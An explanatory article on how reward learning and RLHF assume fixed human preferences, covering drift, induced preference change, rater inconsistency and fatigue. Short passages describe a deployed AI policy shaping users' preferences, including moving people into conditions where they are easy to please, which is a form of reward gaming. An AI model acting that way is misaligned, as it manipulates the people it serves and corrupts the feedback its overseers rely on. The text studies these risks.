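# The assumption of fixed human preferences in reward learning and preference data

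## What does it mean to treat preferences as fixed?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that uses people's choices to estimate what they want. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train the model to give more answers of the kind people chose. An older method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers a person's goals from their observed behaviour. Both usually treat what they estimate as a single quantity that does not change during or after data collection. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this assumption unrealistic because people's preferences change and AI systems may help to change them.

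RLHF is now only one part of the training developers give a model after its initial training on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. But RLHF is still the main stage at which a model learns from people's judgments of style and other qualities that can't be checked mechanically.

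### From choices to rewards

A reward function assigns each outcome or answer a number for how much it is wanted. In a classic reinforcement learning problem, the designer writes this function. In Lambert's thermostat example, the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and the system learns by trial and error when to switch the heater on. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called its policy. A language model is also a policy, and its action is the answer it gives to a prompt.

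Nobody can write a rule as simple as a thermostat's for judging answers to "How can I improve my sleep quality?" Lambert compares two replies. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark room. The other has headings, a list of things to try tonight, a list of daily habits and a note about when to see a clinician. Which is better depends on who is asking, so developers ask people which reply they prefer.

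RLHF does this in three steps, starting from a model that can already follow instructions.

1. Developers collect comparisons. A person sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. The stored prompts, answers and choices are the preference data.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. They adjust it until the answers people chose tend to score above the answers people rejected.
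3. Developers train the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model.

By the third step, the reward model's scores have replaced people's judgements. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, but it normally relies on the same account of how people choose.

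That account is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A to the prompt in question. The sigmoid turns any reward difference into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives close to 100%. Inverting the formula converts a choice probability p into a reward difference of ln(p / (1 − p)). If 80% of people choose a detailed answer over a brief one, the difference is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The probability depends only on the difference, so rewards of 1.39 and 0 give the same probability as rewards of 101.39 and 100.

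The formula allows for disagreement, since a fifth of the people can choose the brief answer without contradicting it, but it has no variable for the date of the choice.

### What stationary preferences are

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, put the missing date back. They set the usual reward r(x, a), for answer a to prompt x, beside a dynamic version r(x, a, t) that may differ from one time t to the next, and they call preferences stationary when they do not change over time. For systems that people use while generating the next round of data, time alone is not quite enough, because the model in use may be what moves the preferences. A fuller definition is that preferences are stationary if the same comparison has the same choice probabilities at every date and under every deployed model. Write P(A over B | x, t, m) for the probability that a person answering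 the developer's comparisons picks A over B for prompt x, at date t, while model m is in use. Stationarity says that

P(A over B | x, t, m) = P(A over B | x)

for every prompt, every pair of answers, every date and every model.

Treating preferences as fixed means assuming that, for each comparison, the probability of preferring one response to the other stays the same. This still allows people to disagree with one another and one person to waver. Preferences may also depend on the question, so that someone wants a worked explanation of a tax form but a one-line reply about a train time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual abstraction similarly: each comparison has one stable target probability, and disagreements among raters are noise around it.

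People's standards can rise without violating stationarity in this sense. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined about 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The analysis kept only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. The share of votes saying that both answers were bad averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. It also rose within the same voter. Yet among the votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most votes were cast. It is as if the reward of every answer had dropped by the same amount, which would not change the result of a formula based on differences in reward. A developer who stored only the A-or-B choices would have seen little sign of the rising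 standards, while one who stored verdicts of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would have mixed different standards. However, the stronger model's share is an average over many pairs, so it could hide changes in how much voters valued a particular quality, such as length.

### Four explanations for one change

Suppose a developer collects comparisons in two periods, each time asking people to choose between a detailed and a brief answer to a question. In the first period, people choose the detailed answer 80% of the time. The developer trains an assistant on these data and releases it. In the second period, people choose the detailed answer 30% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference between the detailed and brief answers changes sign, from 1.39 to ln(0.3 / 0.7), about −0.85.

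The numbers are invented and the swing is deliberately large, but disagreement about length is realistic. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied ratings by 1,396 people of answers from 21 models. It found that the ratings were associated with features such as length and formatting at least as strongly as with text measures of the qualities people had said they cared about. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points out that one user's preferred level of detail may shift with expertise or urgency. At least four quite different things could have happened between the two periods.

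A change in someone's choice could be random inconsistency, since people do not reliably repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use personal information, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

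Participants could produce this result even if their preferences stayed fixed. Someone with a fixed 80% chance of choosing the detailed answer, who decides afresh each time, will match their own earlier choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 68%. The comparison is loose, since participants could also switch to "about the same".

If inconsistency were the whole story in the example, the underlying probability would never have moved and the two periods would differ by luck. With ten comparisons in each period that is just about believable. With a thousand in each, luck would typically separate the two shares by about two percentage points, not fifty. This is the sense in which noise is harmless: Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that independent errors centred on a stable preference fade as labels accumulate, whereas a persistent push in one direction survives any amount of averaging.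 (Their own candidate for such a push, stressful working conditions among raters, is so far a hypothesis.)

Alternatively, people may be comparing different prompts and answers but judging each comparison as they did before, which is called covariate shift. Suppose that in both periods people choose the detailed answer 90% of the time for how-to questions and 20% of the time for quick factual ones. If how-to questions make up six sevenths of the first batch and one seventh of the second, and the rest are factual, the overall share of detailed answers chosen falls from 80% to 30%.

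The answers can shift as well as the questions. Lambert reports a working assumption among developers that the best comparisons use answers from the current family of models. A new round of collection therefore tends to show people new answers, and the "detailed" answers of the second period may be more long-winded than those of the first. Covariate shift thus comes with ordinary RLHF practice, but it does not by itself make a single reward function wrong. A reward model that can distinguish the two sorts of question can be right in both periods, because it can learn a difference of about 2.20 for one sort and −1.39 for the other. A model that distinguishes only "detailed" from "brief" answers cannot be right in both periods, because it has to learn one difference for both sorts of question.

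If enough people in each period to rule out luck compare the same two answers to the same question about sleep, and the share still falls from 80% to 30%, the preferences are not stationary. They may have drifted. Preference drift is change over time from causes other than the model being trained, and Son and colleagues list new information, social influence and changes in who is answering among the possible causes. In this example, people might have learned enough about sleep to need only a reminder, or they might have begun reading on their phones. The developer might also have hired busier people, which would change the preferences in the dataset even if no individual's preferences had changed. People might even have come to expect brevity from using a rival company's terse assistant, which would also count as drift for this developer because the cause is not the model it is training.

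The remaining possibility is that the developer's own assistant caused the change. Having learned from the first period that people like detail, it gave everyone long, detailed answers every day until they were sick of them. This is induced preference change, which is change caused by the deployed model or its earlier versions. It is a case of performativity, in which predictions alter the data they are meant to predict. As Hardt (2026) puts it in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, "The model moves the data." This effect can make a prediction come true, as when users click on what a recommender ranks highly, or make it false, as when drivers all follow the same traffic forecast and jam the road it recommended. The example here resembles the traffic jam. If people had instead come to expect detail, the share might have climbed from 80% to 95%, and the developer would probably have taken this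 as a sign that the training was going well.

A deployed model can also change the data without changing anyone's preferences. People who know that an assistant writes at length may bring it different questions, which is covariate shift even though the model caused it. Hardt allows for changes both in the inputs and in the response to a given input. For squared-error prediction, Hardt shows that changing how common each input is does not, on its own, change the best prediction for any input, provided that they all still occur. Problems arise when the response to the same input changes.

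Drift and induced change both produce label drift, meaning that the same comparison receives different labels at different times. A close term in the literature on changing data is "concept drift", though usage varies. The documentation of *Frouros* (2022), a software library for detecting such changes, uses "concept drift" for a change in the labels that a given input receives and "label drift" for a change in the overall mix of labels, which covariate shift alone can cause.

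Repeating identical comparisons many times would separate label drift from luck and from covariate shift, but not from induced change. Drift and induced change differ only in what would have happened if the developer had never released the assistant, which no record of choices can show. Ordinary preference data contain much less information than these repeated comparisons would. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets open to analysis typically include the prompt, the answers and the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes an unreliable identifier for the person. They usually omit what the person had been reading beforehand.

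Given data from both periods without dates, the fitting procedure returns one reward difference between the detailed answer and the brief one, and treats any choices that don't fit as inconsistency. Son and colleagues point out that such methods treat changes in preference as label noise. If people really were just inconsistent, the number is a reasonable estimate of something they want. If their preferences drifted, it may not describe people in either period. And if the assistant itself wore out their taste for detail, part of what the next model learns about people is a reaction to the previous one.

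## Where do reward-learning methods assume a fixed reward?

The standard reward-learning methods use the same reward function for every observation, and each method makes this assumption at a specific line of its mathematics. Recording the dates of people's choices would not be enough to correct the problem, because the methods have no term for the date.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

To infer what someone wants from what they do, IRL needs an account of how wants lead to actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the simplest one, that the person acts optimally. Real people make mistakes, so later methods usually treat them as noisily rational, with the chance of an action rising exponentially with its value:

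P(action a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b))

The state s is the person's situation, and Q(s, a) is the total reward they can expect if they take action a and then act as well as possible. The sum runs over every action b available to them. Many versions multiply Q by a constant. When the constant is zero, people choose at random, and as it increases, they become more likely to choose the best action.

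The formula allows for a person's mistakes but not for changes in their preferences, because every Q is computed from the same reward function. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual set-up as a single reward function and a stationary policy, meaning that a person who returns to the same state has the same chance of taking each action as before.

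Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the exponential form to whole routes:

P(route | θ) = exp(θ · f(route)) / Z(θ)

Here f(route) lists the features of a route, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, θ holds the weight drivers put on each feature, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The researchers tracked 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, split the records into about 13,000 trips, and looked for the θ that made the routes in a training sample most probable. They called the result the drivers' "collective utility function", and it uses the same θ for every driver and every week.

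With the best-fitting weights, the model's predicted feature totals match the totals in the data. Shuffling the dates of the trips would not change those totals, so if the drivers had avoided interstates for six weeks and favoured them for the next six, the method would have produced weights implying a mild attitude to interstates that nobody held in either half. The model still predicted routes well. On withheld trips, its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72% for a rule that picks the fastest route. But the withheld trips came from the same 12 weeks, so the test is weak evidence about whether the weights would have suited the following year.

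### Reward models and RLHF

When there are only two options and the value of each is simply its reward, the noisily rational formula turns into the Bradley-Terry model:

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

A reward model therefore rests on the same account of choice as IRL, applied to comparisons of answers. Developers fit it by minimising a loss over the whole dataset:

loss(φ) = − Σ_i log sigmoid(r_φ(x_i, chosen_i) − r_φ(x_i, rejected_i))

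The parameter vector φ contains all the network's adjustable numbers, and the sum runs over every label i. There is one φ for all dates, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so a label from two years ago counts as much as one from yesterday.

The next line of mathematics is the objective for training the policy π:

J(π) = E[r_φ(x, a) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))]

The average E runs over prompts x and over the answers a that the policy writes. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from, and β sets the price of moving. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the policy that maximises this objective:

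π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x, a) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example, 80% of people chose the detailed answer over the brief one, and the reward difference was ln 4. Suppose these are the only two answers and the reference model gives them equally often. With β = 1, the best policy gives the detailed answer 80% of the time. With β = 0.5, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, and with β = 0.1 they are about a million to one. A small β can therefore make an assistant produce almost only what the majority prefers.

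The reward r_φ in J doesn't change over time, although the policy π may serve people long after they gave the labels. The reward also doesn't depend on π, so each answer gets the same score however many similar ones people have already received from the policy. The KL penalty doesn't make up for this, because it limits only changes in the answers, and people's tastes can still shift after reading them.

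### Direct preference optimisation

DPO starts from the formula for π*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, a) = β log(π*(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward: an answer has a high reward if the trained policy gives it more often than the reference model did. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from another's. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

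loss(π) = − Σ_i log sigmoid(β log(π(chosen_i|x_i) / π_ref(chosen_i|x_i)) − β log(π(rejected_i|x_i) / π_ref(rejected_i|x_i)))

If training doubles the probability of the detailed answer and halves that of the brief one, the difference in implicit reward is β ln 4.

DPO's derivation substitutes the reward from the training objective into the Bradley-Terry model, and this step assumes that preferences don't change. It works only if the reward behind choices people have already made, which the Bradley-Terry model describes, is the same function as the reward the policy should deliver from now on, which the objective describes. Son and colleagues separate the two by writing r(x, a, t) for the labels and r(x, a, T) for the objective, where T is the present. Their version of DPO gives older labels less weight.

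With a separate reward model, a developer can test the scores against fresh labels before training a policy on them. DPO removes this opportunity because the same weights represent both the reward estimate and the policy.

### Four assumptions

"Fixed preferences" therefore covers four assumptions, and a dataset can satisfy some of them while violating others.

| Assumption | Where it enters | How it can fail |
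|---|---|---|
| All labels come from one reward, whatever their date | The single φ in the reward-model loss | Over a year of labelling, people learn about sleep and come to want less explanation |
| The deployed policy does not affect the labels | The reward has no π in it | People tire of an assistant's long answers |
| A reward learned now still applies later | The old r_φ in the RLHF objective, and the substitution in DPO | Labelling takes one week, and tastes shift the month after |
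| The reward belongs to the answer, not to the condition of the person judging | The reward takes only x and a as inputs | Raters want detail when rested and brevity when hurried |

If a developer collects every label in one week, before releasing anything, old labels and the influence of its own assistant are unlikely to cause problems, but it can still be wrong about what people will prefer next year. The rater's condition can cause problems even when nothing changes over time. If the mix of rested and hurried raters stays constant, the choice probabilities do too, so the preferences are stationary by the definition in the previous section. But a single reward function may describe neither group.

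The conditions under which people judge can also change their labels without changing what they want. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short clips of a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point per move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. The clip with more points wasn't always the one with better decisions, and people could judge by either. The researchers kept the points system fixed. Training people to judge in one of these ways, or showing them the relevant totals, brought their choices close to that way of judging. Rewording the question also had an effect, but only in some settings. For one of the ways of judging, training didn't carry over to a new task, perhaps because it tired people out. The tasks were very different from judging prose, but the researchers see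 a similar weakness in language-model training, which they say relies on a "strong assumption" that the labelling interface brings out stable preferences.

### Where the assumption came from, and what it buys

Economists treated tastes as fixed long before reward learning existed. In the best-known defence of this assumption, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and circumstances, because an appeal to changing tastes can explain anything after the fact. Machine learning adopted the related idea of revealed preference, that choices show what people want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan, Carroll and colleagues trace IRL, RLHF and DPO to this tradition, and object that matching an AI system to a person's "reward" treats preferences as static and independent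 of context.

The assumption of a fixed reward also comes partly from engineering. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out that reinforcement learning developed around control problems, such as minimising a physical system's energy use, where the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. RLHF kept the optimisation methods but replaced the engineer's reward with a model of human preferences, which, they note, drift constantly.

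The assumption has survived partly because it is useful. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 labels a month for a year. If preferences are fixed, all 12,000 labels are evidence about the same reward, and the typical error is about 3.5 times smaller than with one month's labels. If the rest of the model is also right, the estimated reward differences approach the true ones as the data grow. A fixed reward also gives developers a definite best policy to aim for, the π* above, whereas a changing reward defines a best policy only for a given date.

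*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant that watches a person choose repeatedly among several options and then chooses for them, without learning how much the person enjoyed the result. If the person's choice probabilities never change and they pick the best option most often, the assistant can copy their most frequent choice, and its expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. For someone who has to discover the best option by trial and error, every strategy has cases in which the expected total loss keeps growing, at least with the logarithm of time.

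### Can a larger state make preferences fixed?

The standard defense of a fixed reward is that a preference that seems to change is a fixed preference that depends on something the model left out. On this view, someone who wants detail when rested and brevity when hurried has one unchanging reward r(x, a, c), where c is their condition, so the remedy is to add c to the state. Stigler and Becker similarly argued that people who listen to more music as they hear more of it have kept the same taste but built up a skill that makes listening more rewarding.

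A changing reward can always be written as a fixed function that takes a context c as input, because c could be the date. But if the reward can vary with the date in any way, Monday's labels carry no information about Tuesday's reward, and the developer can no longer pool data across days, which is what made a fixed reward attractive. Adding c helps only if its values recur and someone records them.

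Suppose that rested raters mostly choose the detailed answer and hurried raters the brief one. If the share of rested raters falls, so does the overall share choosing detail. The same thing happened in the earlier example when factual questions replaced how-to ones, but a single reward model could handle that change because the prompt showed which kind of question it was. It could handle this change too if the dataset recorded whether each rater was rested or hurried. Otherwise, the same comparison receives different labels with nothing in the data to explain why, and more data of the same kind will not help. Whether a developer faces covariate shift or label drift therefore depends partly on what it records. Preference datasets rarely record the rater's condition, and an assistant would also need to know the user's condition to apply what the reward model had learned.

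Recent history can sometimes stand in for a condition that nobody measured. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, a study of animal behaviour, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) added an animal's last few states to its current one, which they call the most common approach when behaviour depends on the past. Researchers can't measure a mouse's thirst directly, but a mouse that has been away from the water port for some time is probably thirsty. Adding history increases the number of possible states. In a maze of 127 locations, the last two locations give up to 16,129 combinations, although the layout rules most of them out. For an assistant, the earlier turns of a conversation could play a similar role, but only for conditions that show in the conversation.

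Another problem arises if the assistant's answers affect c. A policy could then raise its score by moving people into conditions where they are easy to please, and adding c to the state does not settle whether their earlier or later preferences should count.

### Letting the reward change

If nobody measured the condition, a method can try to infer the changing reward from behaviour alone. Without restrictions on how the reward changes, though, behaviour doesn't determine the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses the result that, for any assignment of values to states at each moment, some time-varying reward reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. Methods for changing rewards therefore replace the assumption of a fixed reward with a weaker restriction.

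One option is to assume that it changes slowly. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, modelled mice whose goals shift with thirst, fatigue and curiosity. They wrote the reward of location s at time t as a weighted sum of a few fixed maps:

r_t(s) = Σ_k α_(k,t) u_k(s), with α_(k,t) = α_(k,t−1) + a small random step

One map u_k might place reward only at the water port, and another only at home. The maps stay fixed while their weights α drift. In a simulated world of 25 locations and 50 time steps, a reward that could vary independently at every location and time step would need 1,250 numbers, while two maps and their weights need 150. The method accurately recovered both the maps and the drifting weights from 160 simulated runs. It then recovered "water" and "home" maps from the records of ten water-restricted mice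 that explored a maze for seven hours.

The method would be harder to apply to preference data. All the simulated runs followed the same timeline, so the method had 160 observations of each time step, whereas a developer may have only one label for each comparison. The method also recovers the rewards at each time step only up to a constant. If every location became less rewarding by the same amount, behaviour would not change. Similarly, Chatbot Arena voters could raise their standards without changing which responses win.

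Other methods assume that rewards change suddenly. Ke and colleagues modeled an animal as switching between hidden modes, such as seeking water or seeking home, each with its own reward, and let the chance of switching depend on the animal's location. On simulated and real animal data, this outperformed versions that ignored history. Shehab and colleagues looked for the explanation with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, keeping each reward for as long as it can explain the behavior before starting a new one. They proved that this finds the minimum number of switches, which is the right answer only if real changes are rare. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) uses a simpler method that fits a separate reward to each segment of a game of snake, taking about nine milliseconds per segment.

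A method can also track a changing reward without detecting when it changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses an algorithm that adjusts its estimate of the reward in steps of constant size. Many learning algorithms shrink their steps over time so that the estimate settles. Constant steps let the estimate follow a reward that jumps, but they also keep it from settling completely when the reward is fixed.

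Chan and colleagues relaxed a different part of the assumption. In their model, the person's true reward is fixed, but the person is still learning what it is, as when trying several ways to arrange a desk. They simulated 50 rounds with four options, each yielding one point with a fixed but unknown probability. In each round, the person proposed an option, the assistant chose which one to use, and the person saw whether it yielded a point. One simulated person usually proposed the option that had done best so far and picked at random a tenth of the time. An assistant designed for this way of learning raised that person's total by 2.13 points. An assistant built on the assumption that the person already knew their own tastes and made only occasional mistakes lowered it by 3.95 points. Four of the five kinds of learner tested did worse with the second type of assistant than with no assistant.

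Assuming a fixed reward does harm when a person has bad luck with a good option and stops proposing it. The assistant takes the person's remaining choices as a settled preference and keeps supplying the alternative, so the person never gets the experience that would change their mind. In a variant where the assistant could act first, an assistant that allowed for the person's learning began by trying options on their behalf, then let them choose for a while, and then settled on one.

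The simulated people were simple programs, so the sizes of the losses won't transfer to real users. But unlike the mouse studies, the model includes the assistant's influence on the choices it learns from. People can only discover that they like something by trying it, and the assistant controls what they try.

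## Why do the preferences in a dataset change over time?

The share of people who choose one kind of answer can change even if nobody changes their mind. It is an average over who labels, what they compare and how each of them judges it:

S(t) = Σ_h a_t(h) Σ_x b_t(x | h) p_t(h, x)

Here S(t) is the share of choices at date t that go to, say, the more detailed answer. a_t(h) is the fraction of labels that come from person h, b_t(x | h) is the fraction of their labels that are for comparison x, and p_t(h, x) is the chance that they pick the more detailed answer in that comparison. A change in b alone is covariate shift. A change in a or p can cause label drift, because the same comparison then gets different labels.

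Suppose that everyone judges the same comparison. In the first period, newcomers supply 80% of the labels and choose detail 90% of the time, while experienced users choose it 40% of the time. The overall share is 80%. In the second period, newcomers supply 40% of the labels, and the two groups choose detail 60% and 10% of the time, so the share is 30%. The change in each group's contribution splits exactly into two parts:

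a₂p₂ − a₁p₁ = (a₂ − a₁)(p₁ + p₂)/2 + (p₂ − p₁)(a₁ + a₂)/2

Summed over both groups, the first part is −0.20 and the second is −0.30, so 20 of the 50 points come from changes in who labels and 30 from changes in how they judge. A developer can calculate this only if it knows which group each label came from.

The causes of a change are rarely easy to separate in real data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sampled over 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, from late 2024 to late 2025. A classifier flagged those in which the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The flagged share rose over the year. Topics with high flagging rates became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so a change in topics can't be the whole explanation. Users might have become more willing to disclose their troubles. Vulnerable users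 might also have made up a growing share of those leaving ratings, since better models give people fewer plain failures to complain about. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new models, but it was gradual, and the paper could not attribute it to any single cause.

### Who labels, and what the developer tells them

Developers change the pool of labellers deliberately as well as by accident. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI favoured candidate labellers who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). A stricter threshold would have changed the labels even if everyone's opinions had stayed the same.

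*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's researchers also revised the labelling instructions throughout the InstructGPT project, partly because they came to understand better what they wanted to measure. Labellers prioritised helpfulness when they judged training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore prefer a helpful answer containing a false claim to a less helpful but accurate one in the training data, then reverse that choice in the evaluation.

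*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* uses the term "extension" for an arrangement in which labellers extend the designers' own judgment. Under extension, new instructions reflect a change in the designers' views, and the labels should change to match. If a labeller privately changes their mind about what makes a good answer, the designers may reasonably treat the resulting labels as errors.

### Different answers to the same question

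The most direct way to see whether p changes is to ask the same people the same questions again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with a difficult moral choice, asking which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants, life-years gained from a transplant and past violent crimes.

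Participants judged 60 pairs per session, and sessions were about two days apart. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions; 132 of them completed all five.

For each repeated pair, the researchers counted the patient a person chose most often as that person's usual answer. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

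This wavering doesn't by itself show that anyone's preferences changed. Keswani and colleagues argue that it is more than random noise, partly because people wavered more on pairs they found difficult. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same pattern for someone with fixed preferences, because a choice between two options with nearly equal rewards is nearly random.

Comparing whole sessions gives better evidence. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then measured how often the models from two sessions agreed about random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). If people's answers only wavered at a constant rate, the models would still disagree, but the disagreement wouldn't increase with time.

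People also varied widely around the average. The researchers split participants at the median on both measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models. 147 people were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, and about 50 were in each of the mixed groups. People with stable answers relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. People who were unstable on both measures used many features throughout and kept changing how much weight they gave to each.

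The unstable participants were also harder to predict. When the researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model separately for each person, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. With GPT-2, a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, although GPT-2 did worse than the individual models for every group. Some gap is inevitable because no model can reliably predict random answers. For the unstable group, individual models trained on one session also got worse as more comparisons passed, which is a stronger sign of change. This trend was clear for three of the four training sessions.

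### Judgments made on the spot

Some people give changing answers because they had no opinion until someone asked. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for similar behaviour in two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rated answers from language models, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers paired very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

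| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Median person's inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The two PRISM figures are far apart, which suggests that a few people rated many similar pairs consistently and pulled the overall rate down. PRISM and PluriHarms aren't directly comparable, because the researchers accepted looser matches in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice.

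In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the person had rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers sorted these pairs by likely cause and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference to express. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it first looked balanced and then evasive. The rest were mostly apparent mistakes. This sorting depends on the researchers' view of what someone could plausibly care about, and it covers only pairs already selected for being inconsistent.

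When people form a preference only as they answer a question, changing the question can cause a lasting change in the data. In PluriHarms, one person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100, but gave a reworded version of the same request a 0. If a developer rewrites its prompts between rounds of data collection, reactions like this could look like a change in values.

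### Practice and fatigue

Labelling can also change the people who do it. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch.

The total number of technique labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average people kept only 65% of their original labels for each technique. Many of the changes were from a broad technique to a more specific one. For example, "liking" lost a quarter of its labels, and some of them went to "labeling", which grew by 46%. People also worked faster and felt more certain the second time. Agreement rose slightly among the psychologists and communication experts, but not among the teachers, parents and adolescents.

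To test whether the later labels were better, the researchers used each set to teach language models the task and scored the models on the dialogues from the middle two weeks. With 30 examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 using the later labels and 0.521 using the earlier ones, on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. A smaller model scored 0.007 higher when fine-tuned on the later labels than on the earlier ones. These small gains are consistent with people improving with practice, but they could also reflect settled habits, because the same people had labelled the test dialogues after a question-and-answer session that followed the first round. The researchers had no independent set of correct labels.

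The same participants also reported a heavier workload at the end, including more effort and frustration. Fatigue and practice can therefore build up together. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which fatigue may have had the larger effect. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, as people do when they stop paying attention. Neither tweet length nor labelling speed explained the fall in agreement.

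Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The later batches took longer and overlapped with university deadlines, which the researchers suggest as a cause of the lower agreement. But students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may have been sitting together and conferring, which could explain some of the early agreement. Rating sentiment is also a different task from stating a preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing preference data for effects of the rater's condition.

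### Second thoughts and outside events

People usually rate an answer before they have used it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that asks users to rate a conversation with an assistant after it ends and again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 conversations and rated 71 of them twice, about 44 hours apart on average.

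Participants changed their trust ratings in 40 of the 71 conversations, and lowered them in 32 of those. In interviews, they described what had changed their minds. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, but a colleague then explained that the employer had repealed it. Another found a recipe confusing when they tried to cook from it, although they had not rated that conversation through the extension.

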